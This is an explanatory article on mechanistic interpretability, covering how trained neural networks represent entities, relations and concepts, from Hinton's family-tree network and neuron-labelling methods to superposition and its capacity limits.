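# Reading a trained neural network as entities and relations, and how far its concepts reduce to single units

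## Entities, relations and the parts of a network

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Developers choose the form of the arithmetic and a training procedure, but they do not write the rules the network follows. The training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. What the network has learned is stored in these weights, in a form that nobody can read directly. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can break the network into parts and work out what each part does, or they can start from a concept people already have and look for the part that corresponds to it.

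The hope is to describe the network in familiar terms, such as saying that it has a concept of a city or that it stores the fact that Paris is in France. The most convenient description would be a list that matches each concept, entity and relation to its own identifiable part of the network. How closely real networks fit such a list is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what counts as a part.

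### Neurons, activation vectors and directions

The smallest candidate is the neuron, a numbered element of a network that outputs one number for each input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with three neurons. The previous layer supplies 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron multiplies these by its weights, 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 respectively, and adds the products to get about 0.67. The same calculation with other weights gives 1.57 for the second neuron and a negative number for the third, which a final step replaces with zero. Together, the three results form the layer's activation vector for this input, (0.67, 1.57, 0).

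A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, along which one can measure any activation vector. For example, a direction with weights of 0.6 on the first neuron and 0.8 on the second gives the vector above a value of about 1.66. A single neuron is a direction in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so a search for concepts among directions includes single neurons. Below, "unit" means any single part proposed as the carrier of a concept, such as a neuron or a direction.

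Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and assigns each token an activation vector. Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds its results to them. The running total at a token's position is called the residual stream. The additions come from attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and blocks of neurons, which work on each position separately. An activation vector therefore belongs to a particular layer and a particular token. In "the capital of France is", the vectors at "France" and "is" differ and may hold different information.

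### Concepts, entities and relations

An entity is a particular thing that facts are about, such as Paris or a person named Colin. A concept is a category or property that a person can describe, such as "is a city". A relation is a link between entities, such as "is the capital of". A fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, is the capital of, France).

These are working definitions, and philosophers have long disagreed about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main views: concepts are mental representations, abilities (such as the ability to tell cats from other things), or abstract objects (the meanings that words express). Philosophers also disagree about how concepts are structured. The classical theory, which defines each concept in terms of simpler ones, such as "bachelor" as "unmarried" plus "man", has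 been criticized for decades. Shani (2026), in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, compared ten formal frameworks on thirteen things that people and machines do with concepts, and judged that none naturally supports all thirteen. Vectors handle graded similarity well and explicit composition less well, while roughly the reverse is true of logic.

Interpretability researchers mostly work without a theory of concepts. They need a concept only to be clear enough that someone can mark whether it applies to each example. A related word, "feature", means a property of the input that the network itself represents, whether or not people have a name for it. "Feature" is no better defined, and Sharkey and colleagues concede that a satisfying formal definition remains elusive.

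*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) matches two rival theories of meaning to two ways of building a network. One theory defines a concept by its relations to other concepts, which naturally leads to a network where each concept is one neuron with no internal structure and the connections between neurons stand for the relations. The other theory treats a concept as a set of features, so each feature naturally gets its own neuron and the concept is a pattern of activity. Hinton objected that feature theories offered little help with structured reasoning, where several concepts play different roles in one fact. He tried to combine the two approaches in his family-tree network.

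### The family-tree network

The network answers questions about 24 people in two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with three generations. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relations connect the people: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. The network receives a person and a relation, the first two terms of a triple, and has to supply the third. Given Colin and "has aunt", it should output Margaret and Jennifer. The trees contain 104 facts, counting each question once even if it has two right answers.

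Hinton's input layer has one neuron for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relations. This encoding doesn't indicate which people are alike, since any two people's inputs are equally different. The 24 person neurons feed a group of six neurons, so information about a person has to pass through six numbers. The 12 relation neurons feed another group of six. Both groups feed a central layer of 12, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output neurons, one for each possible answer.

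Hinton trained the network with back-propagation. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented the method in the same year, with this network as one of its examples.

1. The network processes a question layer by layer. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs to a total x and outputs 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a number between 0 and 1.
2. The procedure compares the outputs y with the desired outputs d and computes an error, E = ½ Σ (y − d)².
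3. Working backwards from the output layer, it calculates for every weight w how fast the error would change if that weight changed, ∂E/∂w.
4. After a sweep through all the training questions, it moves each weight a small step against that slope, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε sets the size of the step. A share of the previous step carries over as well.

Hinton also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each step, so that only weights which kept reducing the error stayed large. He trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 sweeps. By the end, for every training question, the output neurons for right answers were above 0.8 and all others were below 0.2.

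This procedure does not specify what the six person neurons should represent. Hinton worked out their roles from the weights that reach them from the 24 input neurons. Neuron 1 mainly separates English from Italian people. Neuron 2 tracks generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation. Neuron 6 tracks which branch of the family a person belongs to. Most of the neurons other than neuron 1 respond little to nationality, so an English person and the Italian counterpart get nearly the same pattern, and what the network learns from one tree carries over to the other.

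None of the six encodes sex, which Hinton admitted was surprising at first. He explained that each of the twelve relation words already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is always female), so the sex of the first person is redundant. One of the six relation neurons only predicts the sex of the answer. He argued that if the list had contained a word like "spouse", the network would have been under more pressure to encode the sex of the first person too. A concept basic to family life can thus be missing from the place where one would look for it, because the training questions never required it there.

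Hinton used the four facts he had held back to test whether the network could go beyond its examples. He ran the procedure twice, from different random starting weights. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other. An answer counted as right if the correct output was above 0.5 and every other output was below 0.5. (Rumelhart and colleagues report only that the network generalized correctly to the four.) With 24 possible answers, seven successes in eight are unlikely to be luck. Simple association would not have worked either, because in training the person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the right one. But four facts are too few to show how far the generalization extends.

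On Hinton's account, this was possible because features let one neuron serve many facts. He imagined a neuron that becomes active when the first person is old and the relation joins people of the same age, and that then makes old people more likely as answers. Such a neuron helps with every old married couple, including one that did not appear in the network's training data. Linear relational embedding later replaced the relation's neurons with a single linear map, and researchers still ask current language models family-tree questions.

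### Localist and distributed codes

The network uses both of the coding schemes that researchers still argue over. Its input and output layers are localist, so each entity has its own unit. Its inner layers are distributed, where each entity is a pattern over several units and each unit helps represent many entities. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines the two schemes and compares their drawbacks.

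A localist code is easy to read, which makes it attractive for interpreting a network, but it is less suited to learning new things. Learning that chimpanzees like onions changes the connections of the chimpanzee unit and leaves the gorilla unit alone, so the network needs extra machinery to make a sensible guess about gorillas. A new concept also needs a spare unit with suitable connections. Hinton and colleagues estimate that in a network of a million units, each linked at random to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one unit is linked to all six units in a given set is one in a million. A distributed code avoids both difficulties. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, a change to the effects of one pattern changes the effects of the other, and a new concept is just a new pattern over the old units. But similar patterns interfere with each other when they should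 have different effects, and it is hard to represent two things at once over the same units.

The drawback for the interpreter is that no single neuron in this network's inner layers comes close to representing an entity, although one can come close to representing a concept such as "is English". Hinton and colleagues describe a unit in a distributed code as standing for a set of items, and a particular item as the overlap of the sets whose units are active. Colin is roughly the overlap of "English", "youngest generation" and "this branch". The overlap may contain more than one person, since the three features that Hinton names are the same for Christopher and Penelope, a married couple of the oldest generation. No question in the trees requires the network to tell them apart, because they have the same son and daughter and only one of them has a wife.

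### What "this unit is the concept" can mean

Even the phrase "comes close to a concept" is imprecise. A researcher who reports that a unit is the concept "is a city" could be making three claims: that the unit responds when the input concerns a city, that the network uses the unit for cities, and that the unit does nothing else. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

Researchers use labelled examples to test whether a unit responds to a concept. For a single neuron and the concept of cities, they can compare the neuron's output on inputs about cities with its output on other inputs. To search a whole layer, they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from activation vectors alone whether the concept applies. If the probe is linear, its weights form a direction, which is a candidate location for the concept. Probes find only concepts that someone thought to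 label. They also detect correlation rather than causation. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the network's output, and they recommend treating its results as hypotheses. In a layer with thousands of neurons, there is also a fair risk that the probe picks up an accidental regularity in the examples.

To find out whether the network uses the unit, one has to intervene by changing the unit's value while the network runs and observing the output. Ablation removes the value, usually by setting it to zero. Feucht and Bau describe an image classifier in which zeroing one unit that responds to snow lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. Patching replaces the value with one from a different input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of taking activations from "the capital of Italy is" and inserting them while the model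 processes "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the replaced values matter for the difference between the two prompts. The experiment does not show which values matter for what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

Interventions can overstate or understate a part's importance. An artificial value may put the network in a state that never arises in normal use, so a large effect can be an artifact. A small effect can mean that another part does the same job. In Hinton's network, shrinking the weights sometimes led two neurons to develop nearly the same role at half strength each, because the training rule penalized two half-sized weights less than one full-sized weight. The effect of removing either neuron alone would then understate how much the network depends on what the pair represents.

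Showing that the unit does nothing else requires surveying everything that activates it. This was easy for neuron 1 in the family-tree network, since only 24 people could reach it and Hinton could inspect all 24 weights. He still wrote only that the neuron was "primarily concerned" with nationality. His evidence that the network used the neuron was indirect, resting on the fact that useless weights would have shrunk away. A language model accepts any text, so a complete survey is impossible, and researchers usually collect the inputs that activate the unit most instead. In work on the language model BERT that Sharkey and colleagues cite, people read dramatically different meanings into the same directions depending on which dataset the top examples came from. Researchers can find plausible readings even for directions they choose arbitrarily. When they survey a wider range of inputs, they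 often find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several kinds of feature and occur in brains as well as in artificial networks.

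## A concept in one neuron

The simplest hypothesis about where a network stores its concepts is that each concept has its own neuron. If so, interpreting a network would mean labelling its neurons. Neuroscientists debated the same idea about brains long before anyone could test it on a language model, and the evidence in both fields has some of the same gaps.

### Grandmother cells

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical brain cell that becomes active whenever a person sees, hears or otherwise recognizes one specific thing, such as their grandmother. Jerry Lettvin, a cognitive scientist, introduced the term around 1969 in a course at MIT. He told his students about a fictional neurosurgeon who cured a patient's obsession with his mother by removing several thousand "mother cells" from his brain, then moved on to grandmother cells. Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed something similar a few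 years earlier, but for decades people used the term mainly as a joke or as a contrast to the theory that the brain uses distributed codes.

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and colleagues published recordings from single neurons in epilepsy patients looking at pictures of celebrities. Feucht and Bau describe one neuron in the hippocampus that fired for Halle Berry dressed as Catwoman, for drawings of her and for her written name, but not for other famous actors. These images and the name share no visual feature, so the neuron seems to respond to the person.

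The researchers interpreted the result as sparse coding, in which only a small share of cells responds to any one thing, and not as proof of grandmother cells. Other cells probably respond to Halle Berry too, because an electrode samples very few cells and would almost certainly have missed a unique one. The recorded cell may also respond to other people, since the patients saw a limited set of pictures.

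Artificial networks offer a close parallel. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines CLIP, an OpenAI vision system that relates images to text. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a neuron that responds to the comic-book character Spider-Man, people in his costume, pictures of spiders and the written word "spider". The researchers looked at the images that activated each neuron most strongly and generated artificial images to do the same. They judged most neurons in one version of CLIP to be readily interpretable.

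These neurons' labels are only approximate, however. The Spider-Man neuron also responds to ordinary spiders, and a "finance" neuron responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". When researchers made the finance neuron fire by putting text into an image of a dog, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. This suggests that the network uses the neuron, but the text presumably changes many other neurons too, so such attacks are weaker evidence than an intervention on the neuron alone.

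The researchers could not find a neuron for some entities. CLIP can often tell that a photograph comes from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, yet OpenAI reports finding neither a San Francisco neuron nor a neat combination of neurons for "California" and "city". OpenAI suspects that the information is encoded as a direction or some more complicated structure. The researchers also found no exact Jennifer Aniston neuron, although *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* mentions a neuron for the television series *Friends* that fires for her.

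### Network Dissection

Striking examples are weak evidence of how common such neurons are. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead scored every neuron in a layer against a fixed list of concepts. The study used convolutional networks, which process images by applying each neuron at every position in the image, so a neuron's output is a grid of numbers, called an activation map. It took its labels from several merged datasets in which people had marked, usually pixel by pixel, where an image shows a given object, part, material or texture. It tested each neuron on 1,197 concepts as follows.

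1. Run all the images through the network and record the activation maps of neuron k.
2. Find the threshold T that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels where it reaches T. Call the marked region M.
4. Compare M with the region L that people labelled as concept c. The score is "intersection over union", IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|, where both counts run over the whole dataset (leaving out images with no labels of the relevant type).
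5. Call the neuron a detector for c if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest score.

A layer's overall score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

IoU is a strict measure. If M and L are equally large, an IoU of 0.04 means that they share about 8% of their area, and an IoU of 0.3 means about 46%. The threshold in step 2 also limits how high the IoU can be. The neuron marks roughly 0.5% of pixels, so if a concept covers 10% of them, the IoU cannot go much above 0.05 even when every marked pixel is correct. A low score can therefore mean that the neuron marks the wrong places, or only that it marks too little of the right ones.

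Bau and colleagues had human raters check the automatic labels for AlexNet, an early convolutional network that they had trained to recognize types of places. In the last convolutional layer, raters confirmed an earlier human-written description for 194 of the 256 neurons. For these 194, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, raters accepted 37% and 82%, partly because the dataset has few labels for the simple patterns that early neurons respond to. The training task also affected which detectors appeared. A network that learned to colour in black-and-white images had almost no colour detectors, much as Hinton's family-tree network had no neuron for the sex of the first person.

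The paper's most important experiment tests whether single neurons are more interpretable than other directions in a layer's activation space. Researchers had earlier claimed that random combinations of neurons are just as interpretable as single ones. If so, the labels would describe the layer as a whole rather than its individual neurons. Bau and colleagues took the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and applied a random rotation Q to their activation vectors. This gives 256 new directions, each a mixture of the old neurons. The rotation loses no information, since undoing it before the next layer would give exactly the same outputs. But 80% fewer concepts had a detector in the rotated layer, and the number fell gradually as they increased the rotation from none to the full Q.

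So neurons match concepts better than random directions do, though a direction found by searching may match a concept better than any neuron does. The match also depends on how the network is trained. Adding batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

### Formulas in place of labels

A neuron can score badly because the list of concepts lacks the right word. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the scoring method but allowed a label to be a logical formula. The search starts with the single concepts that score best for a neuron. It then joins each to further concepts with AND, OR or NOT, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats both steps until the formulas reach a set length.

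One example is neuron 483 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another image network. The label "water" alone has an IoU of 0.14, and "river" alone has 0.08. "Water OR river" reaches 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" reaches 0.16 (another figure in the paper lists it as 0.13). The neuron apparently responds to water that is not blue, for which the dataset has no label. The gain is larger for neuron 106. Network Dissection labels it "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-term formula that includes pitches, courts and stadiums but excludes football fields scores 0.17.

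Across the layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was inevitable, because the search for longer formulas also includes the shorter ones and keeps whichever scores highest. Mu and Andreas therefore also read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen neurons. They judged that 69% of these neurons had learned a meaningful combination, such as "sink OR bathtub OR toilet". Some combinations shared a visual feature that had no label, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which they interpret as vertical rails. The other 31% were polysemantic, for example "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". Superposition is a proposed explanation for why a network would store unrelated concepts on one neuron.

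Mu and Andreas found that the better a formula described a neuron in the image network, the more accurate the network tended to be when that neuron was active (a correlation of 0.31). In a second network, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was negative (−0.60). Some neurons in this second network respond to shortcuts. One fires when the word "man" appears in the first sentence but not in the second.

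### How a detector can mislead

A neuron can fire on nearly all inputs about a concept and still be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose 1% of inputs are about cities, and a neuron fires on 90% of those and 2% of the rest. In 10,000 inputs, 100 are about cities, and the neuron fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 198 of the other 9,900, so 90 of its 288 firings are correct, or about 31%.

Someone who tests the neuron on equal numbers of city and non-city inputs would see it fire on 90% of the city inputs and 2% of the others, and would call it an excellent city detector. If the false alarms are weaker, its strongest activations might also show only cities. The error comes from ignoring how rare the concept is, and most concepts are rare. The neuron's IoU, counting inputs instead of pixels, is 90/298, or about 0.30, which is more than seven times the Network Dissection threshold.

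None of these scores indicates whether the network uses the neuron for cities.

### Removing selective neurons

If a neuron is the network's detector for a class of images, then removing it should hurt. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for the ten classes of a dataset called CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for the much larger ImageNet. They gave every neuron a selectivity index,

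(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its mean activity for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean activity across all the other classes. A neuron with equal activity for every class scores 0, and one that is active for a single class scores 1. (If firing counts as 1 and silence as 0, the imaginary city neuron scores 0.96.) They then ablated each neuron and measured how much worse the network did on test images.

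A neuron's selectivity hardly predicted the damage from removing it. In the digit network the correlation was 0.095, and many highly selective neurons made almost no difference. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective neurons tended to do less harm, mostly because of the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing selective neurons had no more effect than removing others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports a similar result for a fully trained 50-layer network, where removing class-selective neurons reduced accuracy less than removing neurons at random.

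Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective neurons may mislead researchers about how a network works. They noted, however, that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. A neuron that responded only to wheels could have low class selectivity because it would help to recognize several classes of vehicle.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews conflicting experiments, in which removing neurons selective for edge orientation or linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. In another experiment it covers, removing class-selective neurons lowered accuracy on particular classes, though not always on the class the neuron preferred. Gains on other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged, so an experiment that recorded only overall accuracy would miss these effects. The review suggests that the conflicting results may come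 from removing neurons one at a time. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) gives redundancy between neurons as one reason results for single neurons don't extend easily to networks.

Removing neurons in groups gives a different impression. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites a test on AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Removing the ten neurons most informative about a class of place reduced the network's probability of detecting that class by more than 40% on average. This is good evidence that the network relies on neurons that carry information about the class, but the effect only appeared when ten were removed.

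### Freiesleben's critique

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. He accepts that networks may learn some human concepts, but argues that the evidence that single neurons store them is weak on both conditions.

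On the first condition, he cites *Network Dissection*, where even the best examples shown have an IoU of about 0.3. The paper doesn't justify its low threshold of 0.04. In ResNet, the most interpretable type of network in the study, few neurons pass that threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any neuron. Those that do often match more than one, with up to 37 neurons for "airplane". He is also not persuaded by the pictures that researchers generate to activate a neuron, because different starting points can produce different pictures for the same neuron, and people tend to see familiar concepts in them.

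On the second, he cites a follow-up study in which removing a neuron reduced accuracy on the relevant class by around 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane neurons would probably have only a minor effect on recognizing airplanes. This inference is the weakest step in his argument. If the neurons can compensate for one another's removal, the effect of removing one is weak evidence about the effect of removing all of them, which the AlexNet result with ten neurons suggests could be large.

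Leavitt and Morcos provided stronger evidence, without removing any part of a network, by adding a term to the training objective that made neurons more or less selective for classes. Discouraging selectivity could improve a network's performance, and enforcing it made performance worse. A network evidently doesn't need a neuron for each class to recognize the classes.

The critique works well against the idea of one neuron per concept. It has less force against the weaker claim that a small, identifiable group of neurons is responsible for a concept. Researchers have since tested this weaker claim in language models.

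### Language-model circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for its behaviour on a particular task. Many researchers assumed that neurons were too entangled to serve as the parts of a circuit, so they used sparse autoencoders instead, which rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Each block of neurons in a transformer computes its neurons' values, mixes them through a matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons used the mixed values, which no longer belong to individual neurons. Using the neurons' values from before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

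The main test is subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". The researchers estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying the change in its value between two such sentences by the rate at which the model's preference responds to that neuron. They used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types to pick the neurons with the largest contributions, and 40 new pairs to test the choice. In the test, they replaced every neuron outside the circuit with its average value and calculated

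faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none).

Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb form, measured with the full model, with only the circuit's neurons working normally, or with none working normally. A perfect circuit scores 1, and replacing only its neurons should lower the score to 0. With about 200 neurons, the circuit came close to both scores, and circuits made from sparse autoencoders were no smaller for the same performance. With an older method of estimating contributions, however, neurons still did somewhat worse than sparse autoencoders.

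Arora and colleagues' second test used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, the automatic procedure found 257 neurons with large contributions. The researchers picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the values in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

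Scaling the value of one neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. The neuron is described as responding to the word "is" when referring to state capitals. This is close to what Freiesleben asked for, a single neuron with a recognizable meaning and a matching function.

The other groups look less like one neuron per concept. The "Dallas" group contains two neurons, one described as responding mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. A neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The model seems to represent Dallas and Austin with combinations of neurons that each stand for something broader or quite different, as Hinton's network did with Colin. People also chose these 23 neurons out of 257 partly because their descriptions made sense, which favours tidy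 results. A neuron that matters for state capitals can also serve an unrelated function in other texts, which a circuit for one task cannot show. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) measures how many entries in the learned lists are single neurons that the training procedure has rediscovered. In a sparse autoencoder with 262,144 entries, trained on one layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B, 4.39% of entries pointed in roughly the same direction as a particular neuron (a cosine similarity above 0.5, or an angle of less than 60 degrees). These entries accounted for 19.2% of the active tokens, and they were far more likely than the others to reappear when training was repeated from a different random start. Single neurons therefore account for a disproportionate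 share of what such methods find, but most entries match no neuron, even by this generous standard.

Developers could also try to build networks whose neurons match concepts better. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, most neurons in ordinary networks have many distinct functions. OpenAI's researchers trained language models similar to GPT-2 but forced most of the weights to be zero, which left each neuron with only a few dozen connections. The accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, reports that these models' circuits often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts. Making the weights sparser also made the models less capable.

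## Storing more concepts than there are neurons

A layer with a few thousand neurons has too few for every person, place and topic that comes up in text to have its own. But a direction can combine neurons in any proportion, so a concept without its own neuron may still have a direction. OpenAI suspected that San Francisco was such a concept in CLIP.

In some parts of a network, directions are the only sensible candidates for features. One could apply a rotation like the one Bau and colleagues used to a transformer's residual stream and adjust the surrounding weights so that the outputs stay the same, so the individual numbers there have no special status. Inside a block of neurons, however, each neuron applies its own nonlinear step, often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue that this step encourages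 features to align with individual neurons, while a shortage of neurons works against that alignment.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that an activation vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + f_m(x)w_m

Here h(x) is the activation vector for input x, w_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is the strength of that feature in the input, and m is the number of features. If a sentence is in French (strength 1), is mildly positive (strength 0.3) and has no other features, its vector is w_French + 0.3 w_positive. The network may need a complicated calculation to detect that the sentence is positive, but only the last step, adding the features into a vector, has to be linear.

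Early support for the idea that networks store features as directions came from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Another reason to expect directions is that a neuron can pick out a feature stored along one in a single step, by taking a weighted sum of its inputs.

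Evidence that a network uses directions does not show that anyone can label them, because features need not have names. A network that predicts protein shapes might have a direction for a chemical property that no chemist has named. A direction could also hold an intermediate result that corresponds to nothing in the input, like a loop counter in a computer program.

The formula also does not guarantee that later layers can read the features easily. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, which is the formula above, from linear accessibility, which means that a weighted sum of the neurons recovers each feature's strength. The weights that recover a feature can differ from the direction that stores it. In the paper's example, a two-number vector stores "happy" along (1, 0) and "cat" along (0.5, 0.87). These directions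 overlap, so measuring along the "cat" direction would also pick up "happy". Reading "cat" with the weights (0, 1.15) avoids this, because they give 0 for "happy" and 1 for "cat".

### Three features in two dimensions

With two features and two numbers, careful reading removes all the interference. With three features this is no longer possible, and some information has to give way. Take three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

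w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and here it is −0.5 for every pair. The readout of a feature is the ReLU of the overlap between the activation vector and the feature's direction.

| Active features (strength 1) | Activation vector | Overlaps with w₁, w₂, w₃ | After the ReLU |
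|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the readout is exact because the ReLU removes the interference, which is all negative. With two at strength 1, the readout identifies the right features but halves their strengths. If the second feature had a strength of only 0.4, its overlap would be 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the readout would miss it. With all three equally active, the directions cancel and the vector is the same as for an input with no active features, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs.

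Storing three features in two numbers therefore works only if they are rarely active together. Suppose each feature is active independently on 1% of inputs. Among inputs with any active feature, about 99% have exactly one, so the readout is nearly always exact. If each feature is active on half of inputs, that share falls to 43%.

This arrangement is called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. It also makes the neurons polysemantic, meaning that each one responds to more than one feature. The first number rises with feature 1 and falls as feature 2 or 3 increases, and the second responds to features 2 and 3.

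Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. In their review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of two features that each have their own neuron. Rotating the two features' directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles, so the features do not interfere. The review also covers work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that random starting weights can cause one neuron to represent several features even when the network has neurons to spare.

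### How much overlap a layer can tolerate

Three directions in a plane cannot overlap less than these do. With more neurons there is more room, and directions can come much closer to right angles. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements, provides a guarantee. Give every direction length 1, and let μ be the largest overlap between any two of them, ignoring its sign. If at most K features are active at once and

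μ < 1/(2K − 1),

then different combinations of features always produce different activation vectors.

To see why, suppose two different combinations produced the same vector. Subtracting one from the other would give a sum of at most 2K directions, each with a nonzero multiplier, that equals zero. Let c be the size of the largest multiplier. Along the direction it multiplies, that term contributes c in size, and the other terms contribute at most (2K − 1)μc in total. This is less than c, so they cannot cancel it.

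For K = 5, the largest overlap has to be below 1/9, or about 0.11, so every pair of directions must be within about 6 degrees of a right angle. The Welch bound limits how few neurons can achieve this. With n neurons and m features, some pair must overlap by at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))). For 1,000 features and K = 5, this rules out any layer with 75 neurons or fewer, though 76 may not be enough. When features far outnumber neurons, the bound is close to 1/√n, so even with 4,096 neurons the condition can hold for only about 32 active features at a time.

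The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The three directions in the plane fail it for K = 2, since their overlap of 0.5 is above the limit of 1/3. But if strengths can't be negative, each pair of features covers its own third of the plane, so any two active features can be recovered from the vector. Shi and colleagues explain that suitably random directions allow recovery with far more active features than the overlap condition can guarantee.

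A decoder that achieves this has to search for the small set of features that best explains the vector. The neurons in the next layer cannot search, so Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for weighted sums to recover every feature. Each sum picks up interference from up to K active features, so keeping the total below a tolerance ε means keeping each overlap below about ε/K. Random directions achieve this when the width is on the order of (K/ε)² log m. Garg and colleagues proved that no arrangement does much better, even when the reading weights differ from the storing directions. A decoder that can search needs a width of only about K log(m/K). Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the width needed for weighted sums, but only about doubles the width needed for a search.

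In both cases the total number of features appears only inside a logarithm. For a fixed number of active features, a layer's capacity therefore grows exponentially with its width. Adding a ReLU to each readout, which made the example in the plane work, does not raise this capacity much. These results show that a designer could build such arrangements, but they don't establish that training produces them.

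### Superposition in trained networks

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small trained networks. They generated lists of artificial features x, trained a network to squeeze each list through a narrower layer h, and had it reconstruct the list as x′:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimized the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on more important features.

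In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two dimensions. When features were usually active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

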